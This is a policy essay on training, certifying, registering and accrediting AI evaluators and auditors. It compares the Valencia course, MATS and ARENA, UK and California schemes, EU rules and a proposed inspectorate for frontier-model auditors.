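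*AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a BCS survey in which about 35 per cent of members rated AI as the single biggest skills gap. Those members were mostly describing a lack of people who can use AI well, but some also mentioned the judgement to question what an AI system produces, which is closer to an evaluator's job.

In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for spare capacity among the 3.27 million employees of 403 consultancies that offer machine-learning services. They scored staff profiles on LinkedIn using keywords and language models, and estimated that about 1,100 employees, or roughly one in 2,900, were skilled machine-learning researchers. The 80 per cent interval is wide, from 252 to 3,165, and a résumé is a poor guide to what somebody can do.

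The researchers therefore also set a three-day trial for eight of the firms they had contacted. Each firm had to program a method for removing selected knowledge from a model and add it to existing evaluation software. Three firms scored above 90 per cent and two more earned a conditional recommendation. AI agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 all failed, but those models date from 2025 and agents now do far more of this kind of engineering. Even the best firms wanted an outside senior researcher to specify the goal and direct the research. So money could probably buy engineering help quickly, but people who can decide what is worth testing would remain hard to find.

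There is also no shortage of people who want to learn. More than 600 people applied for 40 places on an AI evaluation course in Valencia, and about 2,200 applied for roughly 120 places in one round of MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety. Some surely applied to both, and many may have been unsuitable. But both programmes had at least 15 applicants per place, so adding places and experienced people to teach would increase the supply of evaluators more than advertising the career more widely.

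### The UK's unfinished skills framework

Nobody has settled what a course for AI evaluators should cover. The UK government and the Alan Turing Institute studied the skills of AI auditors and found that the jobs differ considerably. People who audit a company's governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who examine the technology need deeper technical knowledge. All of them need to understand risks, regulation and their sector, and to be able to assess a system's effects on society as well as its compliance with technical requirements. Britain's occupational standards, which describe what particular jobs require, include many of these skills but don't specify which combination an AI auditor needs.

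The UK government promised in September 2025 to have a competency framework written. In June 2026 it launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which is led by BCS and includes the national bodies for standards, accreditation and measurement. techUK, the technology trade association that runs the consortium's industry advisory group, noted at the launch in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that there was still no agreed framework and that people in the field were "largely piecing it together themselves".

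BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the framework among the consortium's first-year deliverables, due around June 2027. The framework should set out the skills and knowledge practitioners need and show how people could move into the work from cybersecurity, data science and internal audit. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), dated 30 November 2026, describes work on the profession as continuing and mentions no finished framework.

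Once the framework is ready, the government plans to use it to check which training courses already exist before deciding whether to invest in more. A course that depends on that decision is unlikely to start before late 2027, and Illinois will require its first audits from January 2028. Funding a few courses now and revising them later would be quicker, though some would probably teach the wrong things.

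The framework could also go out of date if it describes competence too narrowly, because it would miss the skills that new systems require. AI agents already require new ones. Groves and colleagues warn of this but also think that a field without agreed skills will struggle to become a profession. They recommend separating the skills every assurance practitioner needs from those only specialists need. A hospital evaluator and a bank evaluator could then take the same course on sampling before studying the risks in their own fields.

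The IAPP, a professional association that began with privacy officers, has moved faster. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, published in September 2026, describes the executives who oversee AI in an organisation and the professionals who support its responsible use. Many of those roles are inside organisations that use AI, and a governance manager may know who has to approve a chatbot without knowing how to test it.

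### A course in Valencia

A speaker named Miller complained on the ICAEW panel that "there's no university course for this". The International Programme on AI Evaluation is an attempt to provide one. It first ran from February to May 2026 under the Valencian Graduate School and Research Network of Artificial Intelligence (ValgrAI), and its organisers intend it to become a master's degree. *AI Evaluation Programme*, the organisers' own description, cites a shortage of evaluation experts at AI safety institutes and leading AI companies as a reason for starting it.

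The programme chose 40 fellows from more than 600 applicants, according to *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (Mason-Williams, 2026), an account by a doctoral student who took part. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for all of it, and the scholarships covered tuition, travel and accommodation. The programme's 150 hours consisted of 90 online, 20 of practical courses and 40 in Valencia, according to a copy of its website, *The world's first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation*. Graduates received a diploma worth 15 European credits, where a full academic year is worth 60. A credit normally represents 25 to 30 hours of work, which implies a total of roughly 375 to 450 hours, presumably including private study. The organisers told applicants to expect about 20 hours a week, which is hard to combine with a full-time job.

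The course brought together AI, statistics, the study of how people use computers, and psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities through tests. Psychometrics deals with problems that AI evaluators face every day. If a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right, evaluators need to know whether the score reflects one ability or several, and whether 100 different questions on the same subject would give the same result. Researchers who write examinations for people have worked on these problems for about a century. According to Mason-Williams, the course also covered reliability, safety and effects on society, and its speakers included people from the UK's AI institute, the EU's AI Office, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Google DeepMind.

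The programme gave fellows practice in evaluation as well as lectures. Each module included a small project, and for the capstone study small teams designed and carried out an original evaluation with help from mentors. In the final week the fellows presented their research and took part in workshops and red-teaming exercises. Mason-Williams presented work from AgentGuard, a collaboration with Microsoft Research, on how differences in the behavioural tendencies of large AI models affect their performance on reasoning tasks. He says the programme made him better at judging whether an evaluation measures what it is meant to.

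This programme covers more of the skills an evaluator needs than most short courses could. It is probably strongest on measurement and weakest on audit practice, which people learn partly by dealing with clients who are reluctant to hand over documents. Forty graduates is a large number for frontier work, where ten developers might need about forty full-time evaluators in all. But many of the fellows will stay in research or go to work for developers, and 150 hours cannot turn a statistician into a biosecurity expert. The wider market of hospitals, banks and shops might need more than 400 evaluators, and the programme would have to run eleven times to supply them even if every graduate took such a job.

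### Fellowships and bootcamps

Other programmes teach evaluation as one part of AI safety research. MATS places fellows with established researchers, who supervise a project. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, teaches programming and machine-learning skills for safety work. The two differ from Valencia mainly in the share of their time participants spend on evaluation.

| | Valencia, 2026 | MATS, autumn 2026 | ARENA, 2026 |
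|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 150 hours over about four months, including a week in person | Ten weeks, which most fellows extend by 6 to 12 months | Five weeks, the first optional |
| Places | 40 | About 120 in a typical round | 29 in the January round |
| Time on evaluation | All of it | Depends on the mentor | One week |
| Support | Tuition, travel and accommodation | $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing, housing, meals and travel | Food, accommodation and travel |

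The *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* shows how little a bootcamp can cover. In June 2026 participants spent one week each on the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning, evaluating language models and a project of their own. In that time, someone who can already program could learn to build and run a simple test, but most of what a pharmacist, lawyer or auditor contributes would have to come from elsewhere.

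A MATS fellow gets much closer to real evaluation work if the mentor is an evaluator. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists mentors from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, as well as from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One group works with David Peinador Veiga, who has a doctorate in theoretical physics and later developed biosafety evaluations that Anthropic and Meta used in the published descriptions of their models, according to MATS's *LILA (David Peinador Veiga)*. His career suggests that someone with strong general research skills can move into an unfamiliar field of risk, although the move took him much longer than ten weeks.

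This training is expensive. At the rates in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, the stipend and computing budget come to about $30,000 per fellow over ten weeks, before housing, travel and staff. More than 80 per cent of fellows receive an extension with a higher stipend, which adds $94,000 to $188,000 depending on its length. Those fellows do a year or so of supervised research, some of which may be useful in its own right, so the total is closer to a junior researcher's salary than to a tuition fee.

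MATS's selection process may keep out some people whom evaluation needs. For the summer 2026 round, MATS used language models to screen applicants and score their materials. On the track for experimental research, research skills made up half of the score, technical execution 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. MATS also cut the research score by 40 per cent for applicants whose experience was far from the projects they wanted to join. This scoring makes sense for choosing people who will quickly write good research papers, but it would probably count against an experienced pharmacist or hospital auditor. MATS partly made up for this in the autumn round by adding a biosecurity track and saying it was interested in applicants whom other programmes overlook.

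### Certificates and training at work

Most people in mid-career can't leave work for ten weeks in Berkeley and are more likely to take a commercial certificate while employed. The UK government says that the IAPP's AI governance certificate and training in cybersecurity, data science, internal audit and software engineering may teach some of the skills an AI auditor needs, but it found no clear route from these courses into the job. A governance certificate may help a compliance officer ask better questions, but knowing which records an AI system should have is much easier than discovering that a test score is meaningless.

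Established industries have agreed on minimum training for auditors. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), which reviews audits of how AI components work together, reports that outside auditors working under US aviation certification must complete training in a particular quality-management standard. AI auditing has no such requirement, and not much practice on which to base one. More than 66 per cent of the audits in the review were concepts or proposals, so a teacher would find few completed examples to show a class.

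Assurance firms in the UK mostly train auditors themselves. They told the government that outside courses were expensive and had little practical use. Trainees learn on real clients from experienced colleagues, which is a good way to learn audit practice but only works where there are such colleagues. A firm may also teach its own bad habits, which trainees can't easily tell from good ones.

Brundage and colleagues propose finding auditors faster by recruiting from universities. Graduate students, professors and postdoctoral researchers already have many of the technical skills, and could earn extra money as auditors after some additional training. The proposal would also let people without accreditation join audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis, so that they gain experience under someone accountable for the result. A statistician experienced in designing experiments would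 need to learn about confidentiality, evidence and the limits of a client relationship, which should take months instead of years. Many researchers hope to work for an AI company later, so conflicts of interest would need monitoring.

### Singapore's practice on real systems

PwC tested the Standard Chartered tool as part of Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot. The AI Verify Foundation and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the pilot in February 2025 to work out good practice for testing generative AI in actual use. It paired specialist testers with organisations deploying these products. Singapore also runs a Global AI Assurance Sandbox on the same principle.

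A tester in the pilot has to find out what the product is for, persuade busy specialists to explain what a good answer looks like, and build test cases that reflect the product's customers. On a course, by contrast, a student testing a practice chatbot usually gets a neat dataset and a teacher who knows where the faults are. PwC reported that representative samples were difficult to develop, and that human experts had to shape the criteria and calibrate the automated judge. PwC sells assurance and gains from a growing market for it, but these lessons are specific enough to be useful to other testers.

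Pairing helps organisations that can already test something. It does little for newcomers unless a participating firm brings junior staff along. It also does not make the tester independent, since a firm may hope that the bank will hire it again. A government could deal with the first problem by requiring each tester to include a trainee. It could perhaps also combine the pilot with something like the Valencia course, so that students learn design and statistics before joining a paid test.

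People also learn only the tasks they get to do. Across three joint tests by national AI institutes, Kenya's staff moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record of them running the models. Another round of the same work would improve their task design but give them no practice in running an evaluation.

### Does the training work?

The number of students in a programme is a poor measure of whether it has produced evaluators. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that training programmes for workers affected by AI should be judged by whether people find jobs, keep them and earn more, and that training is effective only when suitable jobs exist. Programmes for evaluators should also be judged by whether their graduates find faults that other people miss.

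Most of the available figures are about employment, and the programmes collected them themselves. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* reports that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open* gives 90 per cent for a similar fellowship in London, with alumni at the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and OpenAI's team for evaluating dangerous capabilities. The percentages don't show how many alumni became independent evaluators. Those on OpenAI's team, for example, evaluate models for the company that develops them.

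MATS has published more detail than most programmes, with frank warnings about it. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni, roughly a quarter of the total, answered a survey. Those who were doing well were more likely to reply. The results are also hard to interpret. In the table, 83 to 100 per cent of respondents in each recent group are at an AI safety organisation and 50 to 100 per cent are at a frontier lab, so many must be counted in both categories. The written summary gives a lower range for AI safety organisations, 50 to more than 80 per cent. According to the summary, alumni also named direct skill development less often than connections and credentials, but in the table "increased research/technical skill" comes first, with 32 mentions against 30 for a stronger résumé and 24 for professional connections. These figures don't show whether MATS mainly teaches people or mainly introduces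 them to employers.

The 29 participants in ARENA's January 2026 round rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10 on average, according to the *ARENA 7.0 Impact Report*, which also lists improved skills and faster career changes among the programme's aims. People can enjoy a course and learn little from it, so testing participants before and after would better show whether their skills improved. *AI Technicians* (2025) shows that this is feasible. That programme trains 15 to 25 people a year for technical work with AI and measured their knowledge and confidence before and after the course. It reported consistent improvements, though changes in course content made overall scores hard to compare between years.

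The evidence for Valencia is so far mainly testimony like Mason-Williams's, and the first fellows finished too recently for anyone to know whether they will stay in evaluation. Even excellent job figures would be hard to credit to the programme, because a programme that accepts one applicant in fifteen picks people who would probably have done well without it. Mason-Williams, for example, was already doing a doctorate on the properties of AI systems when he applied.

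The organisers could avoid this problem by drawing lots among applicants they consider equally good, then comparing those who get places with those who don't. If 80 such applicants drew lots for 40 places, any later difference between the two groups would be due to the course or to chance. With 40 people in each group, the comparison would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 80 per cent in the share who go on to work as evaluators. It would often miss a rise from 50 to 60 per cent, so the organisers would have to combine several years of results.

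They could measure the quality of the work sooner. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions. Agreement isn't enough, since people who took the same course may share the same mistakes. An examiner could also give both groups three days to test a pharmacy chatbot with ten planted defects, including a dangerous answer in Turkish and a set of test scores from the wrong version, then count how many defects each group finds and how many problems it reports that aren't there.

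## Registers, certificates and licences for evaluators

Formal qualifications are meant to let people rely on evaluators whose work they can't check. For example, an examiner could plant ten defects in a chatbot and certify every evaluator who finds at least eight. A pharmacy chain choosing between two testing firms could then ask which one employs certified evaluators, without having to judge the firms' methods. Most of the schemes that governments are building for AI start with something much less demanding than an examination.

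### Who checks whom

An evaluator can register, which puts her on a public list, or earn a certificate if an assessor finds her competent. Her firm can seek accreditation, for which an authority checks that the firm is competent to assess others. A licence gives legal permission to practise, so working without one breaks the law.

| | Who checks whom | Against what | After misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
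| Registration | An office checks an applicant's form | A list of required details | The office can remove the name |
| Certification | A professional body or training provider examines a person | A standard of competence | The body can withdraw the certificate, but the person can usually keep working |
| Accreditation | An authority assesses an organisation that tests, inspects or certifies | Usually an international standard | The authority can withdraw accreditation, and clients who need accredited work go elsewhere |
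| Licensing | The state, or a body it authorises, decides who may practise | Conditions set by law | The holder can lose the right to do the work |

Food safety offers a severe example of the last column. Raji and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration may withdraw an auditor's accreditation if the auditor refuses to show it records or certified a supplier later linked to an outbreak of foodborne illness. An AI equivalent might penalise a firm that passed the pharmacy's chatbot a month before the chatbot recommended a fatal dose. That would make auditors careful, but an authority would need to distinguish a negligent test from a sound one that missed a rare error.

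A scheme's name can be misleading about what type of scheme it is. Professional registration in Britain involves assessing a person's skills, knowledge and experience, so it belongs in the table's second row. California's new register has no entry test, but registration is compulsory for some work, so it is partly a licence. The draft Great American AI Act is the clearest example of licensing. A federal centre would set qualifications for independent verification organisations (IVOs), license them, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules.

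### Britain starts with the people

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: supporting certificates or registration for individuals, quality marks for the procedures they use, or accreditation for their firms. It had found that the quality of what assurance firms sold was unclear. Some certificates in AI assurance already existed, but their quality was hard to establish, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

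A quality mark would show customers that a firm's procedure, such as a bias audit, follows a recognised method. BSI, the British standards body, already sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets using an international standard for measuring bias. But the UK government expected such marks to be slow and expensive. Approval under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. AI assurance firms also combine procedures differently for each client. The most serious risk is that a mark suggests experts agree on a method when they don't, and makes it harder for firms to switch to a better one.

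It was hard to accredit firms because there were few standards to assess them against and their services varied widely. UKAS was running a pilot for organisations that certify AI management systems, which are the procedures a company uses to run its AI work. Such a certificate might confirm that the pharmacy's supplier has somebody approve every update, but it would not show whether the chatbot gives correct information about ibuprofen.

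The government decided to build a profession first, and to do so slowly, because it thought that creating a regulated body and professional standard immediately might be premature. One model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which has written a standard of competence for people in cybersecurity and described the field's specialisms. In its first year, the AI consortium, chaired by BCS, was to produce a voluntary code of ethics, the skills framework, and a map of the information that evaluators need from their clients. Certification would follow, probably beginning with auditors, because auditing is relatively mature. BCS had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and it has an interest in the outcome because it might well run such a scheme.

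A year after the roadmap, techUK's *One year on* (2026) said work on all three tasks was underway and listed the lack of a professional body among the field's problems. British evaluators currently have no certificate that could be withdrawn for careless work, and no AI assurance body holds them to account. A finished code of ethics would help honest people recognise a conflict of interest, but a voluntary code would do little to restrain a dishonest firm until a professional body can investigate complaints and expel members.

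Starting with individuals makes sense while methods are changing, because a good experimenter can learn a new method faster than a committee can approve one. But a tester's certificate is weak evidence about her employer. A competent tester may work for a firm that gives her three days for a three-week job, or that hopes to sell the client something else. Accreditation and contract rules address those problems better than examinations do.

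### California starts with a list

California took nearly the opposite order, making laws before it had any profession of AI auditors to regulate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, both of which put the state's Government Operations Agency in charge. CIO Dive quoted Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who expects them to be a first step towards "more required or expected audits".

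The first law creates a register of AI auditors, which the agency must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. An earlier version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, would have covered only audits that a state statute required. That version might have applied to very few audits, because California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits by July 2026. The final wording also covers compliance audits that companies commission voluntarily. It doesn't seem to cover evaluators who only measure what a model can do.

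Registering should be easy. Applicants give their business details, the California laws under which they audit, any certificates they hold, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards they apply and explain the basis for any claims about their methods' accuracy. The agency doesn't have to test whether applicants are competent, and its website must state that registration isn't an endorsement.

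Most of the law's requirements apply after registration. Each audit team must collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills. An auditor can't assess a system that it helped to build, or assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the client in the previous twelve months. The report must describe what the auditor couldn't examine, and the auditor must keep the supporting evidence for ten years. Auditors can't seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from taking one for a year afterwards, but the legislature dropped that rule, so an auditor can now join the client as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who hopes to do so has a reason to be lenient, even without mentioning it to the client.

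Anyone will be able to report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. This system depends on complaints, but a company that got an easy pass has no reason to complain, and its customers may never see the report, which the law requires the auditor to give only to the client. The auditor's own employees are best placed to notice bad work, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation if they report it. Unless the agency also inspects audits at random, though, it will mostly catch firms whose employees are willing to risk reporting them.

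Licensed accountants still have to register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and reporting if they follow their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This avoids giving accountants two sets of similar duties, and their profession has experience of discipline that AI auditing lacks. However, the board will have to decide whether an accounting firm competently audited an AI system, which is very different from assessing a financial audit.

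### California's designated verifiers

The second law, SB 813, creates a more demanding status, the IVO. An IVO is an auditor that the agency has designated as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing methods to assess them. This is close to what the table calls accreditation. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. IVOs may accept payment from that company at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

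The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria and the procedures for removing an IVO, but the law sets no date for the first designation. Illinois's compulsory audits also start on 1 January 2028, so a developer looking for an auditor during 2027 may not be able to find one on California's list. Grounds for losing the status will include conflicts of interest, false statements in an application or audit report, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. IVOs must also report every year on their methods and on any changes in funding that affect their independence.

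SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called the law a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Its value therefore depends on whether customers, insurers or other governments start asking for IVOs. An audit might also help a company that is sued over harm from an AI system, because the law makes an audit that followed an identified standard relevant to the case but not conclusive.

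An earlier version of SB 813 would have offered companies much more. If a designated private body had certified a system before it injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Developers would have had strong incentives to get certified and to seek out the most lenient certifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad legal protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. Dropping the presumption made the scheme weaker but safer to introduce before anyone knows which auditors are good.

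### Europe has yet to define "qualified"

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for qualified outside evaluators, but the EU has no agreed test for who qualifies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the qualifications as relevant academic or professional expertise and strict security and confidentiality. A doctorate in machine learning might meet the expertise requirement without showing that its holder can test for biological risks. The developer chooses the evaluator, so it is the first to judge whether the evaluator is qualified.

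The Code is clearer than SB 813 about independence. Its glossary, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires an evaluator to have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. SB 813 uses nearly the same phrase but omits "financial", and requires only that financial relationships do not affect the IVO's judgement. A testing firm that gets 70 per cent of its income from one developer could argue in California that its contracts protect its judgement, but in Europe it would have to explain how it could survive losing that developer.

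In June 2026 the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, asked for experts to help it develop requirements for the independence and qualifications of evaluators whom developers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) announced an online workshop on the subject, tentatively on 15 July. The call excluded the requirements for the EU's scientific panel and for experts whom the Commission itself appoints to evaluate models, so the same person could face different rules depending on who hires or appoints them.

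Applicants for the workshop needed experience of high-quality evaluations, a record of influential writing on the subject, or both. These are sensible people to ask, but many probably work for organisations that will later have to meet the requirements. They might favour requirements that their own organisations can meet but newcomers can't. California takes a similar risk, since the working groups advising its agency must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts.

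The AI Office also has a Network of Evaluators, whose members agreed to join when they took part in one of two workshops in 2024 and 2025. Membership shows interest in the subject and perhaps useful contacts, but nobody checks members' competence. The European think tank interface wants the AI Office to run a clear accreditation scheme for the network, so that developers feel safe sharing confidential information with its members. Evaluators would benefit too, because developers are more likely to show a model's internal workings to outsiders whose security they trust.

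Strict credential requirements could reduce outside testing in Europe, because the Code excuses developers from it if they can't find a qualified evaluator. If twenty organisations could competently test for some risk but only four had the right credential, a developer that found all four busy might skip outside testing. The AI Office could avoid this by introducing requirements gradually, or by letting developers use a promising but unaccredited evaluator when no accredited one is free.

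### An inspectorate for frontier auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier models, while leaving room for people without credentials. The basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Above that, auditors could earn endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity, cybersecurity, alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its makers intend) or control (whether safeguards hold even if it doesn't). An organisation could gain accreditation through its credentialed staff and quality management systems. Governments might then require accredited organisations for certain purchases, such as AI for hospitals or the armed forces.

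A virologist without an auditing credential could still judge a model's answers about viruses, working under an accredited lead auditor. The field needs rare specialists for a few weeks a year, and many would decline if they first had to take a course on audit methods, which would make the audits worse. The arrangement has some accountability because the lead auditor could lose accreditation for accepting a specialist's careless work.

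Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The new body would write minimum standards, check whether auditors met them, revoke credentials and impose fines. Governments would have final approval of its standards, but as a private body it could pay more than government salaries to compete for experts. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controlled it. People from outside both AI and auditing would hold a significant share of the board seats.

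This is the most complete of the four schemes, and the only one that no government has adopted even in part. Its authors have an interest in the result, since they include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which might apply for accreditation. They also know better than most people what good work requires, so it makes sense to use their advice and give outsiders enough seats to question it.

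### The case for credentials

The case for formal qualification has three premises: buyers can't judge an evaluator's quality, bad audits mislead people, and credentials can identify competent evaluators.

The first is mostly true of ordinary businesses. A firm that spends three weeks testing a chatbot has to charge more than one that spends three days, yet both can deliver a 40-page report with the same headings. A buyer who can't tell the reports apart will usually choose the cheaper firm, so the careful one will lose work. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38 per cent of tools for governing AI may use measurements that could cause harm, and the buyers of those tools presumably didn't know this.

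Frontier developers, by contrast, have staff who can judge an evaluation as well as anyone, so they learn nothing new from a voluntary certificate. They may also use that expertise to choose a weak evaluator. To be useful here, a credential has to limit whom the developer may hire, as the federal draft would, or matter to outsiders such as insurers, who can refuse to rely on evaluators without it.

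Suppose that 20 of 100 pharmacy chatbots give dangerous advice, and that auditors never fail a safe one. A careful auditor catches 18 of the 20 and passes the other 82 chatbots, so about 2 per cent of those that pass are dangerous. A careless auditor catches only four and passes 96, of which 16, or about 17 per cent, are dangerous. A customer who assumes that every audit is careful will underestimate the risk that a chatbot passed by the careless auditor is dangerous by a factor of nearly seven.

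Even so, the careless audit is slightly better than none, since 20 per cent of the chatbots were dangerous to begin with. It does harm when people trust it too much, for example when the pharmacy dismisses the staff who checked the chatbot's answers. The harm also grows with the legal weight of a pass. Evaluators therefore need a demanding entrance examination if their certificates protect companies in court, but hardly need one to join a register of audits that nobody relies on.

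The third premise is the least certain. Raji and colleagues conclude that research on other fields strongly supports training, standards and accreditation for AI auditors. One study they cite found that when Belgium moved to more rule-based standards, financial auditors made fewer errors and became more independent. Another found that PCAOB inspections improved audits by prompting lower-quality auditors to leave the market.

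The study is a reason to inspect finished audits, but it provides little evidence about the value of an entrance examination, because the PCAOB's inspectors check firms that are already working. Accountants also have long-established rules about what correct accounts look like, whereas AI evaluators often have no agreed right answer to check a colleague's conclusion against, particularly about how dangerous a new ability would be.

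For *Going pro?*, a 2025 study of AI assurance, Groves and colleagues conducted fifteen interviews with people who did assurance or model evaluations, worked on technical standards, or offered training and certification. The interviewees supported certifying professionals and accrediting teams but disagreed about who should do it. They also warned that certificates might not make practice consistent enough to raise its quality. Fifteen interviews can't show how widespread these concerns are, and interviews alone can't establish whether certified evaluators find more faults than uncertified ones.

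An inspectorate could find out over time whether credentialed auditors miss fewer problems by having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access as the first, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Repeating one audit in twenty would add only about 5 per cent to the total cost of auditing. Developers would have to preserve the version the first auditor tested so that the second could examine the same system. Until there are results from repeated audits, governments have better grounds for inspecting auditors' work than for requiring them to sit an examination before they practise.

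### Is it too early?

Trade groups made a version of this objection when they opposed the California register, arguing that AI auditing barely exists. Their letter, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), also said that auditors should have certification, clear standards, duties of confidentiality and real consequences for misconduct. The committee replied, in effect, that the groups had explained why the state needed a framework. It thought the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of any way to decide who may conduct them and by what standards.

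The committee's argument is stronger. The lack of qualified auditors justifies delaying compulsory audits, but not delaying the work of deciding who is qualified. The trade groups also exaggerated the shortage, at least for AI assurance in general. Britain alone had more than 520 companies in the market in 2024, although few of them were independent third parties and fewer still could test a frontier model. The groups' better point is that a register without an entry test may look like the professional body they described but do little of what that body would do. AB 1405 requires auditors to display their state registration number in advertisements, and the number will impress some customers despite the disclaimer on the agency's website.

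The California Chamber of Commerce's doubts about expertise concerned a seven-member commission in an earlier version of SB 813. The legislature dropped the commission, and the enacted law relies on the agency and its working groups. TechNet, another trade association, worried that companies would face conflicting rules because Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and to accept work done under similar requirements where practicable. A federal licence would address it more fully. On the day of the signing, OpenAI said publicly that it would prefer a national requirement, but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

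Credentials may also keep outdated methods in use. If a certificate requires a particular test of chatbots, firms will keep selling that test after agents have replaced the chatbots. Some practitioners told Groves and colleagues that standards already limit the scope of assurance and the conclusions it can support. Others wanted standards because they give evaluators a consistent idea of what to cover. Both groups can be right, since a checklist helps beginners remember the obvious risks but can also stop experts from being paid to look for new ones.

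Examining bodies can reduce this problem through their choice of what to test. Knowledge of one piece of test software goes out of date quickly, but the ability to tell that 40 questions are too few, or that a model has seen the answers during training, will still be useful in five years. Groves and colleagues recommend certificates made up of modular tracks, and Brundage and colleagues' specialty endorsements follow the same idea. An examining body could replace the module on agents every year and leave the statistics module unchanged. It could also give the faster-changing modules expiry dates, so that a certificate from 2027 isn't taken as evidence that someone understands the models of 2031.

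### Who might be shut out

Credentials cost money, and the expense is hardest on small organisations. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The enacted law lets the agency charge annual fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees covered the full estimate and 500 auditors registered, each would pay $10,000 to $20,000 a year. If only 50 registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000. A large accounting firm could pay that from a single contract, but a non-profit with three employees might have to give up covered audits. The agency could prevent this by basing fees on revenue, or the legislature could pay part of the cost.

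Paperwork has a similar effect. Keeping ten years of evidence, writing operating procedures and documenting conflicts of interest may take one person one month a year. That is about 8 per cent of a one-person firm's time and less than 0.1 per cent of a 100-person firm's. Some of this work is worthwhile, because small firms can be as careless or conflicted as large ones. But a regulator that wants small specialists to survive should give them template procedures and let them work under a larger firm's registration, as Brundage and colleagues would let uncredentialed experts work under an accredited lead.

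The most serious loss would be evaluators whom no company has hired. ProPublica's reporters had no auditing credential when they examined the score for predicting reoffending, and the score's maker would hardly have chosen them. AB 1405 seems to be aimed at hired auditors, because it defines an auditor as someone who assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party. Yet its ban applies to any unregistered "person" who conducts a covered audit. A newsroom investigating whether a landlord's screening software complies with California law would probably fall outside the ban, because its reporters can't see the landlord's internal controls. This would be less clear if an employee leaked documents describing those controls. The agency can adopt regulations, and could use them to state that journalism and academic research are not covered audits.

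Outside researchers also need protection from the companies they study, which can suspend their accounts or sue them. Brundage and colleagues want legal safe harbours for good-faith testing. Protection would depend on the researcher's conduct, including whether she discloses dangerous flaws responsibly and avoids taking sensitive data. A professor without accreditation could meet those conditions, but if lawmakers protected only accredited auditors, she would risk losing her account for a test that a registered firm could run safely.

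## Shared methods and shared test software

Two certified evaluators can test the same pharmacy chatbot, report 90 per cent and 70 per cent accuracy, and both be right. One may have written easier questions, allowed three attempts at each, or accepted "ask your pharmacist" as a correct answer. Readers can compare the figures only if both evaluators followed the same method, meaning a procedure that specifies what to measure, how to measure it and what to report. A tool is software that carries out the procedure. Tools are easier to share than methods. Anybody can download a program that puts 300 questions to a chatbot, but it will run without errors even if the questions are bad.

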